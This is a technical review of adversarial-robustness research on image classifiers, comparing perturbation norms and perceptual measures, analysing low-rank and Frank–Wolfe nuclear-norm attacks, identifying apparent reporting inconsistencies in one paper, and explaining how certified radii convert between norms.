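Hand-designed similarity scores such as SSIM can fail badly. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, between a portrait and a copy with another actor's face swapped in. A noisy copy of the same portrait scored only 0.87, although it still showed the original person. An image of a horse scored just 0.36 against a slightly shifted and rotated copy.

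Learned distances have a further weakness, because adversarial perturbations move a network's activations a long way while people barely notice. Sen and colleagues measured distances in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. For just-noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This is a severe test, since the PGD attack had targeted the same network. An attacker can also use the gradient of a learned distance to look for changes that people see but that hardly affect the distance.

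The SCOOTER study compared such measures with 346 people's ratings of six attacks that have no pixel-norm limit. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the ratings of real and attacked images differed by no more than 0.2 points. The gaps were 1.1 to 2.7 points, so none of the six attacks was imperceptible.

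One of the colour attacks, cAdv, had done much better in an earlier test. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, measured how often users preferred the attacked image, with 0.5 meaning no preference. cAdv scored 0.476, or 0.437 with larger changes. The basic iterative method's score fell to 0.332 when its max-norm was raised to a similar level. In SCOOTER, cAdv images averaged −1.67, close to "definitely modified". Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network there, which probably forced cAdv to make stronger changes.

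Among fifteen measures, including LPIPS and SSIM, a learned quality score called TOPIQ had the highest image-by-image rank correlation with the ratings, 0.46 on one colour attack. On the other five attacks, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.27.

Part of this mismatch comes from the study's design, because participants judged whether an image looked modified without seeing the original, while all fifteen measures compare it with the original. A wall repainted in a plausible colour can differ greatly from the original and still look real. Some images also had only about two ratings, which added noise. But noise is a poor explanation for the low result on the diffusion attack AdvPP, where the best measure reached only 0.10 even though the images had about ten ratings each, the most of any attack.

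Their comparison using the Fréchet distance is less reliable. This distance compares whole collections of images, here using features from the DINOv2 network. By this measure, images from the colour attack NCF were the closest to real photographs, although people found them the most obviously modified. But the distance tends to be too high for small collections, and NCF had about eleven times as many successful images as AdvPP, which ranked worst. The ranking may therefore partly reflect the number of images.

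### The reply in favour of norms

Anyone with the two image files can compute a norm and get the same answer, at almost no cost. A learned distance depends on the network that computes it, and human ratings depend on the participants and the question they are asked. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a human study at about £215 per attack, compared with at most $4.90 for ratings from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. But GPT-4o flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images, which people also found hardest to spot. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgments during the search for an attack, which requires people for every image.

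A perfect replacement may also be unrealistic. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image X, all images with the same label are closer to X than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a distance could classify images perfectly from one labelled example of each class, by giving each new image the label of its nearest example. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem that the defence was meant to help with.

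The strongest evidence for keeping norms comes from very small perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka tested an ordinary network that labelled 73.72% of unaltered bird photographs correctly. Changes of at most 1/255 cut its accuracy to 0.15%. People almost always missed changes of that size, so the network's errors were real failures, whatever the ideal measure of similarity may be. For the same reason, Carlini and Wagner could use norms to break a defence even though they declined to endorse any distance.

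A guarantee of robustness is harder to defend than a demonstration of failure because it requires every image within the budget to keep its true label. Some images within the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 do not. These studies found no photograph that people relabel after changes of at most 8/255, but they did not search for one at that budget.

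## Does the norm change which attack looks stronger?

The choice of norm can change which of two attacks looks stronger on the same networks and images. Savostianova and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with a version that limits the rank of the perturbation. Ordinary PGD did more damage when both perturbations had the same Frobenius norm, but the low-rank version did much more when they had the same nuclear norm.

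### PGD with a limited rank

The low-rank attack, LoRa-PGD, stores two thin matrices for each colour channel instead of a full perturbation. U has one row per row of pixels and r columns, and V has r rows and one column per column of pixels. The perturbation is their product UV, whose rank cannot exceed r. Each step works as follows:

1. Multiply U by V in every channel and rescale the result to a Frobenius norm of τ, the budget.
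2. Add it to the image and clip the pixels to their valid range.
3. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to U and V, rescale each to length one, and add them to U and V.

After the last step, the attack builds the perturbation once more from the final U and V.

Limiting the rank adds little computation. If G is the gradient with respect to a channel's perturbation, the gradients for its factors U and V are GVᵀ and UᵀG, apart from the rescaling. The attack computes the same G as ordinary PGD, then does two small matrix multiplications. On an undefended ImageNet network, the low-rank attack took 728 milliseconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 717 for ordinary PGD.

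Savostianova and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD to the end and then kept only the r largest singular values of its perturbation. This took 3,167 milliseconds and gave essentially the same robust accuracy as the low-rank search. The low-rank search therefore saves time but does not find more damaging patterns.

A low-rank perturbation also takes less memory to store. At rank 3, a perturbation of a 32 by 32 channel takes 3 × (32 + 32) = 192 numbers instead of 1,024, though at rank 16 there is no saving. The attack requires the network's gradients, so it does not suit a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Liu and colleagues propose combining low-rank constraints with existing methods that estimate the gradient from those outputs.

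### The reversal

The attacks took ten gradient steps on 5,000 test images from each dataset. Ordinary PGD had a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The low-rank attack in the table uses 10% of full rank, which is rank 3 on CIFAR-10. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defended network | Ordinary PGD | Low rank, equal Frobenius norm | Low rank, equal nuclear norm |
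|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 71.8% |
| Rebuffi2021, CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 83.6% | 67.9% |
| Augustin2020, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Rice2020, CIFAR-10 | 69.8% | 75.2% | 50.8% |
| Liu2023, ImageNet | 67.5% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Engstrom2019, ImageNet | 42.5% | 47.2% | 26.5% |
| Salman2020, ImageNet | 39.9% | 45.5% | 23.7% |
| Wong2020, ImageNet | 30.4% | 35.5% | 14.6% |

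The order of the attacks reverses on all eight networks. The effect of rank also reverses. On Wang2023, raising the rank from 10% to 50% of the maximum strengthens the attack at equal Frobenius norm, lowering robust accuracy from 88.6% to 86.1%. At equal nuclear norm, the same change weakens the attack, raising robust accuracy from 71.8% to 82.2%.

Savostianova and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label was correct. On Wang2023, ordinary PGD changed 15.0% of the predicted labels. The rank-3 attack changed 11.4% at equal Frobenius norm and 28.2% at equal nuclear norm.

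### Why equal nuclear norm favours low rank

A perturbation of rank r with nuclear norm N has a Frobenius norm of at least N/√r, which is 0.58N for rank 3. A rank-32 perturbation with the same nuclear norm and 32 equal singular values has a Frobenius norm of N/√32, or 0.18N. The rank-3 perturbation's Frobenius norm is therefore at least √(32/3) ≈ 3.3 times as large.

PGD perturbations do not have equal singular values, so the true factor is smaller. If their singular values were distributed like those of a matrix of random signs, the rank-3 perturbation would still be at least 2.8 times as long.

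Savostianova and colleagues argue that the low-rank attack does better because it can concentrate its nuclear norm on the most sensitive patterns, while a full-rank attack spreads it over many. But the low-rank attack's extra length would help even if those patterns were no more sensitive than the rest. The comparison is also between an attack that keeps its nuclear norm small and ordinary PGD, which does not try to.

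The comparison at equal Frobenius norm is more informative about the patterns. Ordinary PGD can also produce low-rank perturbations, so the best low-rank attack cannot beat the best one with no rank limit in this comparison. But an attack restricted to three patterns per channel still achieves three quarters of the label changes that ordinary PGD does.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, a half-rank attack that started from an FGSM perturbation reduced robust accuracy to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary PGD. Since the low-rank perturbations are a subset of those available to PGD, PGD must have failed to find some perturbations that fool the network.

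Matching by nuclear norm also affects the comparison more on undefended networks than on defended ones. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a given Frobenius norm have a larger nuclear norm on undefended networks. The low-rank attack's budget is set to that nuclear norm, so its Frobenius norm exceeds PGD's by more on those networks.

### The Frank–Wolfe attack

A better opponent for an attack of limited rank would be one that works within a nuclear budget from the start. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022), in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, present such an attack. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a problem with a limited allowed set by moving repeatedly towards the best point of a linear approximation:

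1. Start from the unaltered image, so that the perturbation E is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Find the perturbation S that raises the linearised loss most within the budget ε. This is the rank-one solution.
4. Replace E by (1 − γ)E + γS, where the weight γ lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

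E and S both have a nuclear norm of at most ε, and so does any weighted average of them. The attack therefore never has to project the perturbation back into the allowed set, which would require a full singular value decomposition in every round.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the current perturbation of a two-by-two image has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). If the gradient's strongest pattern is now the checkerboard, S has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). With γ = ½, the new perturbation has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Its rank rises from one to two and its nuclear norm stays at 1, but its Euclidean length falls from 1 to 0.71.

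The weight γ depends on how far the linear approximation holds. Let a be the linearised gain from moving all the way from E to S, let b be the squared length of that move, and let L bound how quickly the gradient changes. The loss then rises by at least γa − Lbγ²/2. This lower bound is largest at γ = a/(Lb), and the attack uses that value or 1, whichever is smaller.

On MNIST, attacks with a nominal nuclear-norm budget of 1 produced perturbations with an average nuclear norm of about 1.27, probably because of the final clipping.

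### Results on ImageNet

Kazemi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test the attack on a network trained against max-norm attacks. The network labelled 66.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly. They compared the attack with PGD and AutoAttack under max-norm budgets. The sizes in the table are averages over successful attacks. SSIM is the structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images.

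| Attack and budget | Accuracy | Euclidean length | Nuclear norm, as reported | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, 1 | 51.6% | 1.45 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Frank–Wolfe, 3 | 24.9% | 3.62 | 2.91 | 0.99 |
| Frank–Wolfe, 5 | 11.0% | 5.31 | 4.86 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 50.0% | 5.89 | 30.6 | 0.96 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 30.7% | 11.57 | 59.1 | 0.90 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 21.42 | 109.2 | 0.75 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 46.2% | 5.94 | 31.1 | 0.96 |
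| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 25.2% | 11.76 | 61.0 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 2.9% | 23.11 | 120.4 | 0.72 |

The Frank–Wolfe attack with a budget of 3 and AutoAttack at 8/255 reduce accuracy to almost the same level. The Frank–Wolfe perturbation is less than a third as long as AutoAttack's, has about a twentieth of the nuclear norm and has a higher SSIM. The paper's text reports that accuracy under Frank–Wolfe is 23% lower than under AutoAttack for these two budgets, but the accuracies in its table differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

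These ImageNet results leave out the max-norm. AutoAttack limits that norm, so it is the measure on which AutoAttack should do best.

### Four attacks, four winners

The paper's CIFAR-10 results do include the max-norm, as well as a grouped version of the Frank–Wolfe attack, which divides the image into groups of pixels and changes only one group in each round. The network in this table is a ResNet-18 trained against Euclidean attacks, with 90% accuracy on the 1,000 unaltered images. The perturbation sizes are again averages over successful attacks.

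| Attack and budget | Accuracy | Euclidean length | Nuclear norm, as reported | Max-norm | Pixels changed, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, 1 | 32.6% | 1.64 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 1,023 |
| Grouped Frank–Wolfe, 3 | 34.6% | 2.02 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 225 |
| AutoAttack, Euclidean 1 | 33.7% | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.12 | 1,022 |
| AutoAttack, max-norm 8/255 | 24.2% | 1.68 | 4.10 | 0.031 | 1,022 |

Three of the attacks leave about a third of the images correctly labelled, and max-norm AutoAttack leaves a quarter. Their ranking by perturbation size depends on the measure, because each attack has the smallest perturbation by the measure it was built for. The Frank–Wolfe attack has the smallest nuclear norm, the grouped version changes the fewest pixels, Euclidean AutoAttack has the smallest Euclidean norm, and max-norm AutoAttack has the smallest max norm.

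The max-norm column also limits what we can conclude from the ImageNet comparison. On CIFAR-10, the Frank–Wolfe perturbation changes at least one pixel value by 0.24, or 61 brightness steps, which is nearly eight times the common budget.

### Networks trained against other attacks

On three CIFAR-10 networks trained against max-norm attacks, PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%. The Frank–Wolfe attack reduced it to between 41% and 44% with a budget of 1, and to about 3% with a budget of 3. The low accuracy at the larger budget is less surprising given the size of the perturbations. On newer networks, Kazemi and colleagues measured average Euclidean lengths of 3.4 to 3.7 at that budget, about twice the maximum of 1.74 under a max-norm budget of 8/255.

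Against ME-Net, a defence that masks random pixels and reconstructs the image by minimising its nuclear norm, the stronger attack depended on the network. On a ResNet-50, the Frank–Wolfe attack with a budget of 3 left 17.8% accuracy and PGD left 9.1%. On a ResNet-18, they left 4.0% and 5.0% respectively.

Kazemi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with Euclidean PGD at a length of 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they gave all three attacks the same numerical budgets:

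| Budget | Frank–Wolfe | Euclidean PGD | Euclidean AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.2% | 69.4% | 66.6% |
| 1.0 | 33.3% | 41.0% | 33.4% |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 18.9% | 9.6% |

Taken at face value, the Frank–Wolfe attack beats Euclidean PGD and roughly matches AutoAttack, but its perturbations cannot have been limited to an ordinary nuclear norm of 1. A perturbation's Euclidean length is never greater than its nuclear norm, and the Frank–Wolfe perturbations had an average length of 1.64 at a budget of 1. If they had stayed within that limit, the attack would have done about as much damage as AutoAttack using only a small part of AutoAttack's allowed set, which would be a remarkable result.

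The ImageNet results for a Euclidean-trained network are also odd, because its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.9% when the Frank–Wolfe budget increased from 1 to 1.5. A larger budget cannot make the best attack weaker, so either the search for an attack did worse at the larger budget or one of the figures is wrong.

Training on Frank–Wolfe attacks helps mainly against the same kind of attack. At a nuclear-norm budget of 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 28.2% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for a max-norm-trained network and 11.5% for a Euclidean-trained one. Against max-norm AutoAttack at 4/255, it kept only 50.1%, while the max-norm-trained network kept 65.1% and the Euclidean-trained one kept 61.3%.

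### Nuclear norms that are too small

The nuclear norm of a matrix is never less than its Frobenius norm, so the sum of the nuclear norms of the three colour channels is never less than the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Kazemi and colleagues give this sum as their formula, both in the paper and in its earlier version, *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*. Yet they report nuclear norms below the Euclidean lengths for every Frank–Wolfe attack on ImageNet, such as 2.91 against 3.62.

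The likeliest explanation, which the paper does not mention, is that the reported values are averages over the channels rather than sums. The true totals for colour images would then be three times as large. Several other figures fit this explanation:

- On MNIST, which has only one channel, every reported nuclear norm is larger than the corresponding Euclidean length.
- If each channel's perturbation has rank one and a nuclear norm of 1, the whole perturbation has a length of √3 = 1.73. The Frank–Wolfe attack on CIFAR-10 comes close to this, with 1.64.
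- A random-sign pattern of size 8/255 has a nuclear norm of about 4.8 on one CIFAR-10 channel. AutoAttack's reported 4.10 is close to this if it is an average. If it were a sum, each channel would have about 1.4, not far above the rank-one minimum of 1.0, which would be strange for an attack that does nothing to limit the rank.

A test on classifiers certified by randomised smoothing supports the same conclusion. Smoothing guarantees that the labels of some images will not change under any perturbation up to a given Euclidean length. For one network, the guarantee covered 52.3% of images at a length of 0.25. The Frank–Wolfe attack with a nuclear budget of 0.25 reduced the network's accuracy to 48.7%. If the budget had limited the ordinary nuclear norm, the perturbations would have stayed within the guaranteed length, and accuracy could not have fallen below 52.3%. A channel average of 0.25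 allows lengths of up to 0.75, which the guarantee does not cover. The gap of 3.6 points is only supporting evidence, because smoothing guarantees hold only with high probability and the two figures may come from different test images.

If the values are averages, the Frank–Wolfe attack uses 64% longer perturbations to match AutoAttack's effect on the Euclidean-trained ResNet-18 at a budget of 1.

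The same figures help to explain the reversal in the low-rank experiments, which explicitly report the nuclear norm as an average over channels. On Kazemi and colleagues' ResNet-18, Euclidean AutoAttack perturbations of length 0.5 had a reported nuclear norm of 1.05, or 3.15 summed over the three channels. A perturbation with rank 3 in each channel has at most nine non-zero singular values, so if its nuclear norm also totals 3.15, its length is at least 3.15/√9 = 1.05, about twice that of the AutoAttack perturbations. Doubling the Euclidean budget from 0.5 to 1 lowered the same network's accuracy under PGD from 69.4% to 41.0%. On Wang2023, the low-rank attack's advantage at equal nuclear norm was 13 points, so the extra length alone could plausibly account for it.

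### Lengths that count untouched images

The paper averages perturbation lengths differently for CIFAR-10 networks trained with newer methods, which distorts those results. For the AT-AWP network, it reports an average Euclidean length of 0.54 for AutoAttack at 8/255, but elsewhere it reports 1.68 to 1.69 for successful attacks with the same budget. An average of 0.54 is implausibly short, since AutoAttack changes nearly every pixel and the maximum length is 1.74.

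It makes sense if the average includes images that AutoAttack left unaltered, each with a length of zero. AutoAttack lowered this network's accuracy from 85.57% to 53.90%, so it changed the label of 31.67% of the images from right to wrong. If only these images have a perturbation, with an average length of 1.69, the overall average is 0.3167 × 1.69 = 0.54. The same calculation works for all six networks in that part of the paper:

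| Network | Share of images fooled | Predicted average length | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-AWP, CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TRADES-AWP, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LBGAT, CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AT-AWP, CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TRADES-AWP, CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| LBGAT, CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The paper does not describe its average in these terms, but six matches are hard to put down to chance.

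This error makes Kazemi and colleagues' own attack look worse. On AT-AWP, their Frank–Wolfe attack with a budget of 1 left 36.5% accuracy, and its perturbations had an average length of 1.49. They are shorter than AutoAttack's, whose corrected average length is 1.69. With the uncorrected figure of 0.54, the Frank–Wolfe attack looks stronger than AutoAttack but seems to need perturbations almost three times as long, and Kazemi and colleagues concede that it distorts the image more in the usual norms.

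Structural similarity (SSIM) changes in the same way. The reported averages are 0.982 for AutoAttack and 0.973 for the Frank–Wolfe attack. An unaltered image has an SSIM of 1, so AutoAttack's average implies about 0.943 for the 31.7% of images it altered. Those images are less similar to their originals than the Frank–Wolfe attack's images are.

### Matching attacks by their effect

One can compare attacks by fixing the network's accuracy and comparing the perturbations, instead of fixing the perturbation size and comparing accuracy. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) does this for Lp norms with exponents from 1 to 2. For every combination of network, dataset and exponent, it uses the perturbation budget that cuts accuracy to a third of its value on unaltered images, so a network that starts at 90% drops to 30%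 under every norm.

They tested nine networks on four datasets. For each perturbation they measured sparsity, meaning how far a few pixel values account for most of the change, and smoothness, meaning how little the perturbation alters when one blurs it or predicts each pixel from its neighbours. One of their sparsity scores, the Hoyer measure, is

(√n − L1 norm / L2 norm) / (√n − 1)

for n pixel values. It is 0 when all the changes have the same size and 1 when only one value changes.

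Smoothness rose with the exponent and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked at about 1.3 instead of at 1, the exponent that researchers usually associate with sparse attacks. Eilers and colleagues conclude that exponents between 1.3 and 1.5 give the best balance between the two. The best value was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

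The exponent at which sparsity peaks depends partly on the attack algorithm. Eilers and colleagues used an attack called ℓ1-APGD at exponent 1 and a Frank–Wolfe attack for general exponents from 1.01 upwards. On a CIFAR-10 image, the norms with exponents 1 and 1.01 differ by at most about 8%, yet the Frank–Wolfe perturbations were clearly sparser on most networks. Eilers and colleagues acknowledge that this difference comes from the algorithms.

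The best exponent also depends on their scoring rule. They rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 across the exponents, then choose the exponent whose worst score is highest. This gives a score that barely varies as much influence as one that varies a lot. They did not test whether people find the balanced perturbations harder to see, and they did not include the max-norm or the matrix norms in the experiment.

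If attacks are matched by effect, the sizes of their perturbations can be compared in every norm, but the attacks can't be ranked by strength because they all do the same damage by design. The CIFAR-10 attacks that left about a third of the images correctly labelled come close to such a match, and each attack's perturbation was the smallest of the group when measured in that attack's own norm.

### Tests on video

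Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, compared nuclear-norm attacks on a different task. Their attacks add the same perturbation to every frame of a surveillance video to stop Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, from detecting people and vehicles. They measured success as the number of boxes the network draws on the attacked frames divided by the number on the clean frames. This ratio is 0 when the network detects no objects and above 1 when it draws extra boxes.

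They compared their own method, AO-Exp, with LoRa-PGD at three ranks and a Frank–Wolfe attack. AO-Exp penalises the nuclear norm instead of capping it, and a variant keeps only the largest singular value. The table shows averages for two of their three datasets, PETS 2009 and CW4C (a set of street-camera clips).

| Attack | PETS: box ratio | PETS: nuclear norm | CW4C: box ratio | CW4C: nuclear norm |
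|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% of full rank | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 |
| LoRa-PGD, 50% | 0.67 | 60.9 | 0.41 | 65.2 |
| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 |
| AO-Exp, one singular value | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 |

A higher rank made LoRa-PGD more effective here, whereas Savostianova and colleagues found the opposite at equal nuclear norm. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the nuclear norms here were not equal. All three versions had a nominal nuclear-norm budget of 60, but the 10% version used only 36 to 40 of it, and the full-rank version slightly exceeded it. The full-rank perturbation was therefore one and a half to two times as large in nuclear norm as the 10% version's.

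The advantage of AO-Exp over the Frank–Wolfe attack is more convincing. On the CW4C clips, their perturbations had similar nuclear norms, but AO-Exp removed 81% of the boxes and the Frank–Wolfe attack removed 18%. The comparison is still not quite even, because AO-Exp ran for 100 rounds and the Frank–Wolfe attack ran for 30.

On CW4C, the variant with one singular value removed about as many boxes as half-rank LoRa-PGD, with less than a quarter of the nuclear norm, so it looks far more efficient by that measure. But its perturbation could still be longer in the Euclidean norm. A rank-one channel has a Euclidean length equal to its nuclear norm, here 14.3. The clips are 440 pixels high, so half rank is 220, and a rank-220 channel with a nuclear norm of 65.2 could have a length of only 65.2/√220 = 4.4. Jacob and colleagues report the nuclear norm and the average absolute change but not the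 Euclidean length, so their results don't show which perturbation is shorter.

The overall ranking averages each attack's rank on three scores: the box ratio, the overlap between the boxes on attacked and clean frames, and the nuclear norm of the perturbation. This gives an advantage to attacks designed to minimise the nuclear norm, because that score makes up a third of the result.

### What a fair comparison must report

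A perturbation's final size can differ from its nominal budget, so a comparison of attacks needs the sizes measured after clipping. Shirian and colleagues matched sizes image by image when they compared capped and uncapped attacks under a limit on the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm). For every image on which a capped attack fooled the model, they recorded the sum it had used, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that sum as its budget.

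On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the typical largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, but the total change was the same, so a smaller total size cannot explain why capped perturbations look different. Shirian and colleagues also compared LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance, on images where both attacks succeeded. Otherwise, the averages could differ just because one attack succeeded on harder images.

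*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) sets out similar conditions for comparing attacks with local limits on the change. Both attacks must use the same images, labels, budget, local limits and valid pixel range, and start from the same perturbation where possible. The paper does not attribute the gap between its capped and uncapped results to the cap, because the two budgets were chosen separately.

A paper that reports a nuclear norm for colour images must also state whether it adds, averages or pools the channels. If it reports an average perturbation size, it must state which images the average covers. Readers can check for hidden zeros, as in the CIFAR-10 case, if the paper also gives the accuracy on unaltered images and the number of images each attack fooled.

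Search effort can matter as much as the norm. In one of Shirian and colleagues' tests, an uncapped attack fooled a transformer on 63.5% of the images, while the same attack with a cap of 32/255 fooled it on 78.8%. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation the capped one could, so it must have missed some that worked. In a similar case on the ResNet-50, running both attacks five times instead of once cut the capped attack's lead from 4 percentage points to 2.

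Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks by how close they come to the best perturbations found by any attack in the benchmark. Against one network, five software libraries' versions of max-norm PGD all succeeded on every image with about 1,000 forward passes each, but their scores ranged from 77.4 to 96.9 out of 100. Savostianova and colleagues built on one of these libraries, Torchattacks, whose version scored 88.6. Their experiments used Euclidean PGD, so the score does not apply directly, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with a stronger baseline. A report should therefore name the code, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

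*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) avoids relying on a single budget. It searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image and plots robust accuracy over the whole range of sizes, separately for four measures: the number of changed values, the L1 norm, the Euclidean norm and the max-norm. It ranks defences by how far each one's curve lies below the best one. With this method, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the Euclidean norm.

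Reporting several norms lets readers check whether one attack is stronger than another under all of them. An attack that fools at least as many of the same images, with perturbations no larger in any of the norms, is at least as strong whichever of those norms is used. If the ranking changes with the norm, as it does for the four CIFAR-10 attacks, researchers need to specify the norm when they call one attack stronger.

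## Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

The norms bound one another, so a proof of robustness in one norm always implies robustness in the others, though usually at a smaller budget, which can be too small to be useful. Test results carry over less predictably, because a network trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another.

### Converting a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a classifier keeps its label for an image under every perturbation up to some size, called the certified radius. If the certified Euclidean radius is r and the image has d pixel values, the certificate also guarantees a max-norm radius of r/√d, because a perturbation's Euclidean length is at most √d times its max-norm.

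A Euclidean certificate of radius r = 0.5 converts to a max-norm radius of 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.33/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image. An 8-bit file cannot store a third of a brightness step, so for the larger image the converted certificate covers no stored image except the original. The Euclidean certificate still covers one-step changes to any 16,256 of that image's 150,528 pixel values, about 11% of them.

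For one channel, the Frobenius norm is at most √P times the spectral norm, where P is the length in pixels of the image's shorter side. For three channels in block form, the factor is √(3P). A certificate with Frobenius radius r therefore covers every perturbation with a spectral norm up to r/√P for one channel, or r/√(3P) for three. It also covers every perturbation with a nuclear norm up to r, because the nuclear norm is never smaller than the Frobenius norm.

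| Guaranteed by a Euclidean radius of 0.5 | 32 by 32, one channel | 32 by 32, colour | 224 by 224, one channel | 224 by 224, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm radius | 0.0156 | 0.0090 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| Spectral radius | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Nuclear radius | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

From the small images to the large ones, the max-norm radius falls by a factor of 7, but the spectral radius falls only by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The nuclear radius does not depend on image size or number of channels if one adds the channels' nuclear norms. If one averages them over three channels instead, the nuclear radius falls to 0.17.

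These radii are worst cases, and a particular classifier may withstand larger perturbations. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, the true max-norm distance to the decision boundary is about 1.25 times r/√d, so the conversion underestimates robustness only slightly in this case.

### Bounds computed from the weights

The factor √d also enters certificates that use the norms of a network's weights. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, studied networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies the image by a weight matrix W, applies an activation function that never enlarges differences, and scores each label with a weighted sum of the results. Let v be the output weights of a wrong label minus those of the correct one. Three steps bound how much an attacker can raise the wrong label's score relative to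 the correct one:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most the length of v times the length of the change in the hidden layer.
2. The change in the hidden layer is at most the spectral norm of W times the Euclidean length of the perturbation.
3. Under a max-norm budget ε, the length of the perturbation is at most ε√d.

Together they give

gain ≤ ε√d × (spectral norm of W) × (length of v).

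Replacing the spectral norm of W with its Frobenius norm gives a second, looser bound. The weight matrices in these experiments had 500 rows and 784 columns, so the second bound can be up to √500 ≈ 22 times as large as the first.

Step 3 can give a very loose bound. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit that copies one pixel of a 28 by 28 digit. A perturbation with max-norm 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1, but the formula gives a bound of 2.8.

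Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the conversion in their own certificate. They bound the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the dual norm for a max-norm budget, over the whole allowed set. They compute the bound with a semidefinite program, a matrix optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. It was tighter than the bounds from the spectral and Frobenius norms of the weights on all five networks they compared. A network trained with their method mislabelled 4.2% of unaltered MNIST digits, and the certificate proved that no attack with a max-norm of 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised it to about 15%. Networks trained with a penalty on either weight norm did worse, with PGD alone pushing their error above 35%.

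For deeper networks, one can multiply the spectral norms of all the layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, warn that the resulting bound can be arbitrarily loose, because it also covers parts of pixel space where no real images lie. A 2026 theorem in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* still uses this method, covering several norms at once, with a factor of √d for the max-norm and 1 for the Euclidean norm.

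### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a Euclidean certificate. To label an image, one adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has probability p, which is above one half. By a theorem of Cohen and colleagues from 2019, the smoothed classifier then keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than

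r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

In practice, one estimates p from a finite number of copies. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used 100,000 copies and accepted a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all the copies receive the same label, these settings prove only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

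This ceiling sets the minimum noise for a max-norm certificate. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and therefore a σ of at least 0.46, almost half the brightness range. For the leaderboard's limit of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image, the radius is 6.1 and σ must be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range. Noise that strong hides all but the coarsest features of a photograph.

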